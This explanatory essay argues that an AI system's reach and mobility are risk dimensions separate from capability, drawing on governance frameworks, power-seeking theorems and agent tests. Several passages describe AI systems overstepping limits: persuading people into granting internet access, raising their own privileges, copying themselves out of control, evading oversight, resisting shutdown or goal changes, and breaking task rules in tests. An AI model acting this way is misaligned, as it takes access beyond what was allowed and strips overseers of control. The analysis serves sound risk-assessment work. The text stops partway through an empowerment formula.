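# Reach and mobility as a dimension of AI risk distinct from capability

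## What do reach, mobility, capability and autonomy mean?

The reach of an AI system is the set of people, objects, data and other systems that it can affect from where it runs. Reach differs from capability, which is how skilled the system is, and from autonomy, which is how far it acts without human direction or approval. For example, a chess program that can beat every human may affect only a board on a screen, while a crude controller on a factory valve can flood a building.

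The safety frameworks of leading AI developers generally include tests of capability, as Chin notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Standards for robots define the space that a machine can sweep. Whether AI risk assessment should treat reach as a separate dimension is an open question, and the people who discuss it use different terms. Sienicki and Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), list "access" as a condition of risk alongside capability and autonomy. Larsen, in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* (2025), written for the World Economic Forum, uses "authority" for the permissions and system access that an organisation grants. Other authors prefer "action space" or "efficacy". These terms overlap with reach but do not match it exactly.

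### One model in four settings

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text in reply. Suppose four companies use the same model. The first puts it in a chat window. The second builds an email assistant that can read and send a user's messages. The third uses it to control an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a hospital patient's vein at a set rate. The fourth installs it in a robot that carries parcels along pavements. This example is simplified, since a real pump or robot would have other software between the model and the motor, but it holds skill constant. The model has the same knowledge of pharmacology in all four places, but an arithmetic error can send a drug directly into someone's bloodstream only when the model controls the pump.

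The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, the engine, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. By these definitions, the example has one model and four systems. Reach is a property of the system, while capability comes mostly from the model, although memory and surrounding software can add to it.

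The email assistant, the pump controller and the robot could all count as AI agents. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), there is no agreed definition of an agent, but agents usually have some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. They act through tools, which are functions that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside the model. To call a tool, the model produces a short structured request, such as the name of a "send email" function with an address and a message. Ordinary software then carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. If a developer removes the function, the same request has no effect.

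*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something. The email assistant uses a perception tool to search the inbox and an action tool to send a reply. Stein also separates narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a particular cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as control of a web browser or the ability to run any code. General-purpose action tools add the most to what an agent can do. IMDA gives the example of a computer use agent, whose main tool is a computer with a browser, so it can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing.

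### Physical, network and distribution reach

Physical reach is reach through a body or a connected device. It includes the space the device can sweep, the force it can apply and the tissue it touches. The pump sweeps very little space but has a great deal of contact with tissue. Robot engineers have precise terms for the spatial part. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot's maximum space as everything that its moving parts, the tool on the end of its arm and the object it is working on can sweep. The restricted space is the portion that remains once limiting devices have set bounds the robot will not exceed. The operating space is smaller again and covers only the motions that the current task commands. None of these volumes depends on how well the robot plans.

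Network reach is the set of accounts, files, services and machines that a system can read or change through software. IMDA grades it roughly, from tools confined to a sandbox (a closed environment where they cannot affect other systems), through an organisation's internal systems, to outside services. IMDA also separates read access from write access. An assistant that can only read a mailbox cannot delete a message, but it can expose the mailbox's contents to the user or anyone else who sees its output.

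Listing the connections is hard because there may be several routes to the same thing. Stein notes that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code-execution tool with access tokens. Someone who checked only for the Drive tool would miss the other two routes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls resources of this kind affordances, and points out that an organisation that has to grant one can still limit its use through permissions, for example by allowing an assistant to read email but not send it.

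Distribution reach is the number of users, copies and dependent systems through which one model has effects. A pump serves one patient at a time, but ten thousand pumps running the same model serve ten thousand patients, and a fault in the model is present in every pump. Stein describes the general case, in which many agents run on the same few language models, so an alignment failure (roughly, a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend) passes to every agent built on the faulty model. If those agents have tools for high-stakes actions, one bad update could cause correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. The chat window has the least direct reach of the four settings but may well have the most users.

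Its effects, however, pass through people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) observes that chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on the output, for instance by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, whereas agents can cause harm directly. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) build this difference into their measure of "efficacy", an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. They distinguish simulated environments, mediated environments (where the agent influences the outside world only through human intermediaries) and physical environments. The chat window operates in a mediated environment, and the pump and the robot operate in physical ones. The email assistant doesn't fit these categories well, because it can delete a file without a human intermediary but doesn't move a tangible object. The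 same problem arises with one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples, a financial agent that executes trades worth millions of dollars. This is a good reason to give network reach its own name.

### Mobility

Mobility is the ability to change one's physical reach by moving, or one's network reach by passing from one system to another. ISO defines a mobile robot as one "able to travel under its own control". An infusion pump on a wheeled stand has no mobility in this sense, because a nurse has to push it. ISO treats a mobile platform's maximum space as the full volume it could in theory reach by travelling. The delivery robot can touch only what is within about a metre at any moment, but over an afternoon it can touch anything along a district's pavements, unless markers on the ground or limits in its internal map keep it to certain streets.

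Mobility is harder to see in software. An email assistant that can only read and send messages is confined to the mailbox. If it also has a browser tool, and an old message contains the password to a shared company drive, it can get into the drive even though nobody listed the drive among its connections. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives a stronger case, in which a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Stein adds that agents that build their own tools expand what they can do without any human effort. Because this kind of mobility comes from combinations of tools and credentials, a reviewer who looks at each tool separately may not notice it.

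### Capability and autonomy

Capability here means what a system can do with every resource the task needs. The model's capability in pharmacology is how well it would do in an exam with the right reference books, whether or not it is connected to a pump. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, ties capability to performance on evaluation benchmarks and autonomy to how much an agent acts without user involvement.

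The survey takes that contrast from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which illustrates it with an example agent. The agent has one model, one set of tools and one environment, an ordinary computer with a file system, a browser and a terminal. It always receives the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes over five levels, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the terms used here, the agent gains autonomy, but its reach stays the same because its tools and computer do not change.

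Stein divides the ground three ways:

- **Autonomy** is the ability to fulfil tasks without external direction or controls. It depends on how people configure the system. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri ask for the user's input at most steps, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can run through many steps from one prompt.
- **Goal complexity** is the ability to pursue a high-level objective over a long period by breaking it into parts and adapting the plan. It depends on the model and its memory. A customer service agent on an older model such as GPT-4 typically handles simple requests, while a research agent on a newer one can keep its place through a long project.
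- **Action space** is the set of actions that the agent can take, and its tools define it.

Goal complexity is the part of capability that concerns planning. Action space is close to reach, but it counts actions. Sending an email is a single action whether the address book holds three names or thirty thousand, while reach depends on those names. Stein partly closes this gap by also recording how widely and in which countries people use a tool.

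IMDA uses a software engineering agent to show that action space and autonomy can vary separately. With little of either, the agent sees lists of files but needs approval to open one. With more autonomy and a similarly small action space, it searches and reads any file by itself but cannot write to files or contact outside systems. With a larger action space but little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. With more of both, it browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result independently. Larsen gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy and low authority. A personal digital assistant may work across several systems and handle sensitive data, so Larsen thinks it needs much more scrutiny.

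Sources differ on what "capabilities" means. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which sets out a framework for governing agents, defines capabilities as the actions that a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has. IMDA also gives "capabilities" as another name for action space. Removing the email assistant's send function makes it less capable in this sense, but doesn't change its capability as measured by benchmarks.

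The second clash concerns autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from the autonomy an organisation allows it, and compares this with an employee who is able to do a task alone but has to ask first. However, the paper's scale of allowed autonomy rises from a single local task with a person in full control to organisation-wide operation under policies set in advance. Because scope and independence increase together on this scale, an agent that has very wide reach but needs approval for every step has no obvious place on it.

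### Where reach enters a risk assessment

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Exposure is the people and things it could harm, severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is the chance that the harm happens. A loose roof tile is a hazard, but if the street below is empty, nobody is exposed to it. The table compares one kind of hazard, a misplaced decimal point in the model's output, across the four settings.

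| Setting | What the slip does | Exposure | Possible severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Shows a dose ten times too high | Anyone who acts on the answer, and their patients | None if someone checks; otherwise a fatal overdose |
| Email assistant | Sends the wrong dose to a hospital ward | Patients of every reader who relies on it | As above, with more readers and no sure way to recall the message |
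| Infusion pump controller | Runs the pump at ten times the intended rate | One patient, at once | Death, with some drugs |
| Delivery robot | Sets a speed ten times too high | Pedestrians along the route | Injury, depending on the robot's weight and motors |

Reach sets the exposure in each row. It sometimes affects severity too. Contact with the bloodstream makes death a possible result of an error inside the pump. Reversibility also matters here. IMDA compares an agent that schedules meetings, which can simply reschedule them after an error, with one that sends email to people outside the organisation.

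IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. It lists access to sensitive data, the scope of an agent's actions and their reversibility under impact, and autonomy and task complexity under likelihood. Access to external systems appears under both, and a connection that lets an agent affect other systems often also exposes the agent to outside influence. An agent that can contact outside services may leak data to them or overload them with requests, which raises the impact. An agent that reads the open web may also encounter text that an attacker has planted to redirect it (prompt injection), which raises the likelihood.

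Chin classes some dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, as hazards in themselves, which places them at the start of the chain. Propensity, a system's tendency to choose one behaviour over another that it could equally well perform, affects how likely harm is. Stein attributes this tendency to the underlying language model and holds that the available tools determine whether it turns into harmful action. Stein does not consider a large action space a harm in itself.

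### The reach of a system and the reach of a harm

Some taxonomies use "reach" differently. Chin characterises catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including reach, meaning how far the consequences spread. Consequences are internalised if they fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity, and external, or "spillover", if they extend to third parties. An assessor can list much of a system's reach in advance from its tools, permissions and travel limits, but the reach of a harm depends on what happens after something goes wrong. In a supply-chain case from IMDA, an agent invents one inventory figure, and later steps then order far too much stock or far too little, even though the agent's connections haven't changed.

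Either one can be large while the other is small. The pump acts inside a human body, but a wrong dose will usually harm only that patient. A person who used the chat window's answers to build a weapon could hurt people on another continent, though the chat window itself touches nothing. Chin marks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as internalised, even though their listed consequence is mass injury and loss of life, which suggests that this dimension does not measure the number of victims. Distribution reach involves counting the users, copies and dependent systems attached to a model when no accident is in progress. If the delivery robot stalls in front of a fire engine, its reach extends to one vehicle, but the harm falls on people in a building several streets away.

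## Is reach independent of capability?

The infusion pump and the chat window in the earlier example show that reach can differ while capability stays the same, since both run the same model. Whether reach and capability are independent is a harder question, because "independent" has several meanings. Two properties are conceptually independent if one can define each without mentioning the other, causally independent if changing one does not change the other, and statistically independent if knowing one does not help predict the other across many cases. Height and weight in people are conceptually independent but not statistically independent, because tall people tend to be heavier.

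Reach and capability are conceptually independent if capability means skill with every necessary resource supplied. They are not causally independent, because a skilled system can sometimes obtain more access, and more access can sometimes add to skill. They are probably not statistically independent either, at least among the most capable systems. They are still different properties, and an operator can often change one without changing the other.

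### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

The most developed argument for treating reach and capability separately comes from Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced AI systems. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues trace an AI system's effects back to their causes so that auditors can check each link. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its affordances (such as internet access), capabilities and propensities.

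A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it has a way of obtaining them. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities include the contextual ones, plus whatever it could do with affordances that it could eventually make available to itself from its present position. Each set contains the one before it:

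contextual ⊆ reachable ⊆ absolute

For example, a system may have the absolute capability to browse the web, but without an internet connection it has no contextual capability to do so. A trained model in storage, with no computer running it, has an absolute capability to hold a conversation but no contextual or reachable one. Sharkey and colleagues also give the example of GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers on its own. If it can browse the web, it can use an online calculator, so six-digit addition is among its reachable capabilities.

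Contextual capability therefore mixes skill with present reach. The step from contextual to reachable capability depends on mobility.

Sharkey and colleagues plot absolute capabilities and affordances on separate axes and call them orthogonal, meaning that either can change without the other. They recommend more auditing as either increases. Training on a fixed collection of text, for example, may greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities, but its contextual and reachable capabilities hardly change because all it can do during training is output predictions about the text. If the developer later connects the finished model to the internet, its contextual and reachable capabilities increase sharply while its absolute capabilities stay the same, so an auditor who had tested only the model would see no reason to test it again.

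For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances. Their list of affordances includes how widely the system is distributed (distribution reach) and its actuators and interfaces (physical and network reach). It also includes guardrails and "scaffolding", software that passes a model's outputs to tools or other models. They want developers to release systems in stages, for instance to trusted evaluators first and to the public last, with an audit before each stage.

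Reach and capability are independent partly by definition. Absolute capability already accounts for every affordance a system could have, so giving the system one of them cannot change its absolute capability. The chart is therefore a good argument that the two are conceptually independent, but it does not show how they relate in practice. Sharkey and colleagues expect them to become linked in very capable systems.

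### Limiting access while capability is uncertain

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, apply the distinction in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues call capabilities and propensities intrinsic factors, and recommend acting on three extrinsic factors instead: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

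A system's deployment context combines its use case with its environment. An army might use one system only to scan and transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both systems have the same environment, but their use cases are very different, and only the targeting system is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such contexts, a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and complexity or lack of time could let it spread before anyone could respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research itself.

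Permissions limit the use of an affordance, but they also depend on it. A system with permission to publish posts on a social media site cannot use that permission until someone connects it to the site. Deployment context then determines what the system can affect. An email assistant with the same tools and permissions can affect flower orders in one business and medication orders in another.

Stix and colleagues start with these factors because, they say, researchers do not know enough about the intrinsic ones. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities and propensities a system would need to cause a loss of control. Even where they agree on a broad capability, they disagree about its parts. Many worry about autonomous replication and adaptation, for example, but they differ on whether a system would strictly need to copy itself to be dangerous. Thresholds are also unsettled. In 2025,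 Anthropic set one for AI research at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind based its threshold on whether AI had substantially accelerated AI progress. Neither company expressed its threshold in terms of loss of control. Researchers also have no agreed way to account for several moderate capabilities that become dangerous in combination.

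An organisation can decide what access to give a system without settling any of this. If an assistant doesn't need a browser for its task, for example, the organisation can leave it out. The argument concerns what people know and can change today. It does not show that reach matters more than capability, and Stix and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to work on capabilities. It requires only that limits on access keep working whatever the system's capability turns out to be, not that reach and capability are fully independent. Stix and colleagues doubt that the limits always will, for reasons discussed below.

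Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, take a more cautious view of how the factors relate. They summarise the potential of an autonomous system to affect the outside world as "capability + autonomy + access". The plus signs mean that the properties combine, not that anyone can add them up. On this scheme too, identical models can have different risk profiles. A fuller version of the scheme has five factors:

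Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

Here Π is the system's potential for consequential action, C is capability, A is autonomy and X is external access. P is persistence, or how long and how continuously a process runs, and S is strategic competence, or how well the system anticipates and adapts to the responses of others. Sienicki and Sienicki leave the function g unspecified. They treat the factors as separate questions, but do not assume that the factors are independent, that all of them must be high for harm to occur, or that raising one always raises the danger.

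### A different line between capability and affordance

The conceptual test depends on where one draws the boundary, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* draws it differently. The paper, by researchers at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university, sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability framework for organisations that use AI agents. In this framework, capabilities are actions, including running code, making business transactions, controlling a computer's mouse and keyboard, and "Internet & Search Access". Affordances are the components and design of the system: the language model, tools, instructions, memory, access controls and monitoring.

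This nearly reverses the usage of Sharkey and colleagues, whose standard example of an affordance is internet access. Here, internet access is a capability, and the language model, which supplies most of the skill, is an affordance.

The framework sets rules for actions rather than tools for practical reasons. Several competing search services let an agent do the same thing, while a single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets it do many. Separate rules for each tool would soon be out of date. Rules about actions last longer and are easier for people without technical training to understand. The framework can then apply stricter controls to systems with more capabilities.

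Most of the capabilities on the Singapore list are what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities, so the two frameworks do not conflict on any fact. The Singapore list also contains cognitive capabilities, such as planning and choosing the right tool, but it treats skill and access as entries of the same kind. This difference matters when someone wants to know why a system is risky. A strong model and a weak one with the same permission to send official letters would both have "Official Communication" on their list. The framework shows that an organisation can manage agents without separating reach from skill, but it gives no reason to think that the two are inseparable.

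### Can a capable system obtain more reach?

Sharkey and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own chart. Suppose a system's only contact with the world is a terminal where researchers type questions and read its answers. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it is very good at persuasion, it may be able to talk the researchers into connecting it to the internet, so its reachable capabilities could be dangerously large. The self-built tools and stray passwords described earlier are other routes to greater reach. In each case, a more skilled system could end up with more reach than a less skilled one that started with the same access.

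Reach is therefore not causally independent of capability. How much capability can extend a system's reach depends on where the system starts, because every one of these routes uses some reach it already has. A model in storage cannot persuade anyone, and a model at a terminal can persuade only the people who read its answers. If none of those people has the authority or the means to connect it to anything else, persuading them does not extend its reach. The people and machines around a system therefore limit where it can go, even if it is very capable.

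Operators can tighten those limits. Sharkey and colleagues suggest guardrails that require an advanced agent to ask for human permission before it uses the internet, spends money, runs code or copies itself. Stix and colleagues want organisations to plan for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. That possibility partly weakens the first suggestion, because requiring human approval is a good defence against an agent that builds an unplanned tool but a weak one against an agent whose main skill is obtaining approval.

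The objection also changes what an assessor has to estimate. Anyone with access to a system's configuration can list its connections on the day of release without knowing how capable it is. But to estimate what it might be connected to a month later, the assessor needs to know how well it writes software, finds information and persuades people, so the forecast of reach depends partly on capability.

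### What the power-seeking theorems assume

A system can be able to gain access without tending to do so. The usual argument that capable systems will have this tendency is called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different goals will all pursue resources, access and continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

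They model the world as a finite Markov decision process. It consists of a finite list of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in one state leads to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total of discounted reward. The power of a state s is then

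POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the best total reward an agent can obtain starting from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't control where it already is. E is the average over a range of possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the average ability to achieve a range of goals. It is related to empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of an agent's influence on future states.

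Their main example amounts to a robot at a junction. The robot can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it cannot come back. The right-hand room has two places where it can stay for as long as it likes. The left-hand room has one such place, and another that the robot must leave after each visit. Each place has a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown leaves only one future, so the formula gives it a power of 1/2, the average of a single random number. In the right-hand room the robot can settle wherever the reward is higher, so the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The left-hand room has a power between about 0.58 and 0.67, depending on γ.

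A choice that gives a robot more power is not optimal for every goal. If the reward for shutdown is very high, the robot should shut down. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of swapping a reward function's rewards among the states, and count how often each choice is optimal. In a simplified case, suppose a robot could end up permanently in one of three situations, including shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown receives the 3 in two of them, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four.

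The general results have the same structure. If the futures that follow one action include a relabelled copy of the futures that follow another, and the two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, then the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the swapped reward functions as the other action. It follows that in many environments, optimal policies for agents that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if the rules stay fixed and the reward function varies, most reward functions make it better to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

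The theorems assume a finite environment whose state the agent can observe, an optimal policy, and enough symmetry for one set of futures to contain a copy of another. "Most" means a majority when every permutation of the rewards is counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function instead of picking one at random. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

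The model is useful for relating reach to capability because it treats power as a property of an agent's position. Two perfectly skilled agents have different amounts of power if one is in the right-hand room and the other has shut down, much as the same language model has different reach when it runs a pump than when it answers in a chat window. This fits the view that reach and capability are conceptually independent. The theorems are less informative about causal independence than people often suppose, because they assume perfect skill and so cannot show that a more skilled agent seeks more reach than a less skilled one.

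### From optimal agents to trained ones

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring the result closer to real systems. They assume that the agent has learned one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces the choice in a new situation. This removes the need for an optimal policy, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that it introduces another idealisation by assuming that training gives the agent a goal and that the agent reasons from it. The same paper notes that Turner has since argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these theorems to trained models.

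Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Agents have several goals and do not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would be useful to Thorstad for many purposes, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if there were no risk of being caught.

Thorstad also raises a more technical objection, which replaces the model's single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that the agent can wander through but never leave. Each state might correspond to an internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available in either room, so the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as entering a room. If a defender of the theorem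 accepts this, the threat can easily be remedied by teaching agents about Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument that they will avoid shutdown relies on that number.

These are good objections to the claim Thorstad mainly addresses, that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. They are weaker objections to the claim that capability can create reach. An agent that acquires one credential it did not need has widened its reach, and it may have done so only to finish a task.

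Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea. Tarsney models an agent as choosing between branches of a decision tree, and assumes nothing about its goals except that it maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it values the outcomes. In this model, power is useful for a wide range of goals. But one often cannot rank two options by power without knowing what the agent wants, so the result often gives no prediction. For example, an agent might have to choose between access to a mailbox and access to a security camera, where neither includes the other. Tarsney finds that predictions become more reliable when an agent has a good chance of obtaining absolute or nearly absolute power, but everyday choices about access are usually far from that.

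### How often agents overstep in tests

Two experiments from 2026 measured the tendency directly. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models administer a simulated computer system and looked for attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task required. Across 2,800 tasks in four conditions, the estimated rate of such behaviour, corrected using human judgments, ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. The method detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted models to do it, so the low rates are unlikely to come from an insensitive test. The researchers found other problems more pronounced, including models exploiting loopholes in the task and resisting changes to their goals.

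*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office and computing tasks that had both an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules prohibited in most versions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs. Some shortcuts involved using another team's resources or interfering with a shutdown, but others were simpler forms of rule-breaking, so the 5.1% figure does not measure how often agents widened their reach.

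Blocking the official route raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that an operator who restricts an agent's permissions so tightly that it cannot finish the job by legitimate means may recreate the condition in which the models in this experiment broke the rules most often.

Even at a low rate of 5%, an agent that performs a thousand tasks a day oversteps about fifty times a day. The tests provide little evidence about whether more skilled models overstep more often. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues record task completion separately from shortcuts with this kind of question in mind, but ten models are too few to separate the effect of skill from other differences in how companies train them. Neither experiment tested whether a model could persuade a person to give it more access.

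### Tools that add skill and tools that add reach

Reach also affects capability. GPT-4 with a browser can add six-digit numbers that it may not be able to add alone. Scaffolding can have a similar effect. In the Tree of Thought method, one model proposes steps towards an answer, another evaluates them, and the system continues with the most promising. If a capability test allows tools, a system with more tools will often score higher, and it becomes unclear whether the score reflects the model or its connections.

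A tool can improve a model's answers, extend the set of things it can affect, or both. A calculator makes a model better at arithmetic but gives it no way to affect anyone. A function that sends email lets the model reach everyone in the address book but wouldn't help it in a pharmacology exam. A browser that can fill in forms does both, since the model can use it to look up answers and place orders. An assessor can ask which of these effects each tool has.

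Sharkey and colleagues' definitions give the same result in principle, because a tool changes a system's contextual capability but not its absolute capability. In practice, nobody can observe absolute capability directly, because every test gives the system a particular set of affordances. Sharkey and colleagues concede that behavioural tests can prove that a system is able to do something, but not that it is unable to. A benchmark score therefore measures contextual capability in the test setting, and readers need to know which tools the testers allowed in order to interpret it.

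Some changes are hard to classify as changes in reach or in capability. Sharkey and colleagues treat the instructions that a developer places before a user's message, and the databases in which a system looks things up, as parts of the system itself. If a developer adds a technical manual to those instructions and the model learns a new skill from it, the system's absolute capabilities have grown. If the model learns the same skill from the same manual through a browser, the skill counts as a reachable capability. Installing a tool can change both reach and capability at once, because tools often come with a prompt that teaches the model how to use them.

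Access has a more lasting effect when a system trains on its own interactions with an environment, which Sharkey and colleagues call online training. The system needs some affordances to interact at all, and it learns from the data those interactions produce, so it keeps the skills it gains after the access ends. The distinction between the two functions of a tool is still useful for most deployed systems, but it does not make reach and capability causally independent.

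### Do people give abler systems more reach?

Reach and capability could rise together even if no AI system obtained access by its own efforts, because people may give more capable systems more access, as Stix and colleagues expect. A system that can handle complex work is more valuable with wide access than with narrow, so the economic benefit of granting access grows with capability. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company or country that holds back may fall behind a rival that does not. Stix and colleagues think organisations may be careful at first and then gradually give systems more affordances, more permissions and more sensitive work.

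Sharkey and colleagues give theft as another reason reach may rise with capability. Expensive and capable models are attractive to thieves, and the original developer cannot control what a thief connects a stolen copy to. A highly capable future system might also be better able to copy itself out of the developer's control. They conclude that absolute capabilities and affordances "may become positively correlated at high levels of absolute capabilities". Both they and Stix and colleagues are predicting from plausible mechanisms, and neither group measured a correlation across deployed systems.

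If the predictions are right, reach and capability are not statistically independent in the systems that matter most. Even so, measuring one might not be able to replace measuring the other. Doctors record both height and weight, though the two are correlated, because a dose or diagnosis may depend on whether a patient is heavier or lighter than their height would suggest. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a system may receive broad permissions while performing poorly on long tasks, and that a highly capable one may work under close supervision.

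The correlation creates a problem for the strategy of limiting access, because people have the most incentive to relax the limits on the most capable systems, which are also the most likely to find a way round them. Stix and colleagues accept that restrictions on deployment context, affordances and permissions may therefore not be enough in the long run. They fear a "state of vulnerability", in which an advanced system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong.

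For now, many systems are far from the trend. A rating that inferred reach from capability would overestimate the reach of a very strong model in an isolated laboratory and underestimate that of a simple controller attached to an infusion pump.

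## Can reach be measured without measuring skill?

Suppose a hospital replaces the language model in its infusion pump controller with a much better one and changes nothing else. The controller should score higher on a capability test but the same on a pure measure of reach, because the motor, the settings and the patient are the same. Some existing measures of reach come close to meeting this standard, but several also measure skill, and the purest of them is a poor guide to how much harm a system could do.

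### A scale from E.0 to E.5

The simplest approach is to sort systems into levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do this for efficacy by combining judgments of how much an agent can change within its environment and how much that environment matters to human life.

| Causal impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
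| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| None (the agent only observes) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

An agent with constrained impact can take few actions, or its actions have small effects that are usually local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial and lasting changes, and one with comprehensive impact has close to full control of its environment.

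Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at E.2 because it can influence what people decide but cannot act without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3, and a Waymo self-driving car gets E.4. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets only E.1 because it has mastered the game but can affect only the result. A much weaker Go program would presumably also get E.1, so in this case the scale separates reach from skill.

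The rows do not guarantee that reach is measured separately from skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent's impact as the level of control it can exercise over outcomes, which depends on both skill and tools. One could argue that AlphaGo has comprehensive control of its board, which would put it at E.3, the same level as Claude. They avoid this result by treating the rules of Go as a constraint. To rate reach alone, an assessor would have to do the same in every case and choose the row from the actions that the setting allows, not from how well the agent uses them.

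In the running example, the chat window belongs at E.2 with ChatGPT-3.5. The pump controller has few actions, but they are physical, so it gets E.3. The delivery robot gets E.3 or E.4, depending on how long its effects on other people in the street last. The email assistant falls between the mediated and physical columns, though Claude's rating suggests E.3. A pump that can kill a patient and an assistant that can send an embarrassing email may therefore share a level. The levels only rank systems, so E.4 is higher than E.2 but not twice as high. The pump's level also stays the same if the hospital connects ten thousand of them.

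Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the ratings as rules of thumb for use before deployment. They expect some uses to need different weightings of the three environments, and they suggest speed, scale and reversibility as possible additions. In a footnote, they propose a way to quantify the rows using a measure called empowerment.

### Counting outcomes in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the later state of its environment. Channel capacity comes from the mathematics of communication, where it means the most information that a sender can get through a line. Here the agent's choice of action is the message, the environment is the line, and whatever happens afterwards is what arrives at the other end. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, define the empowerment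 C of a state s in a form equivalent to this:

C(s) = max I(S′; A | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

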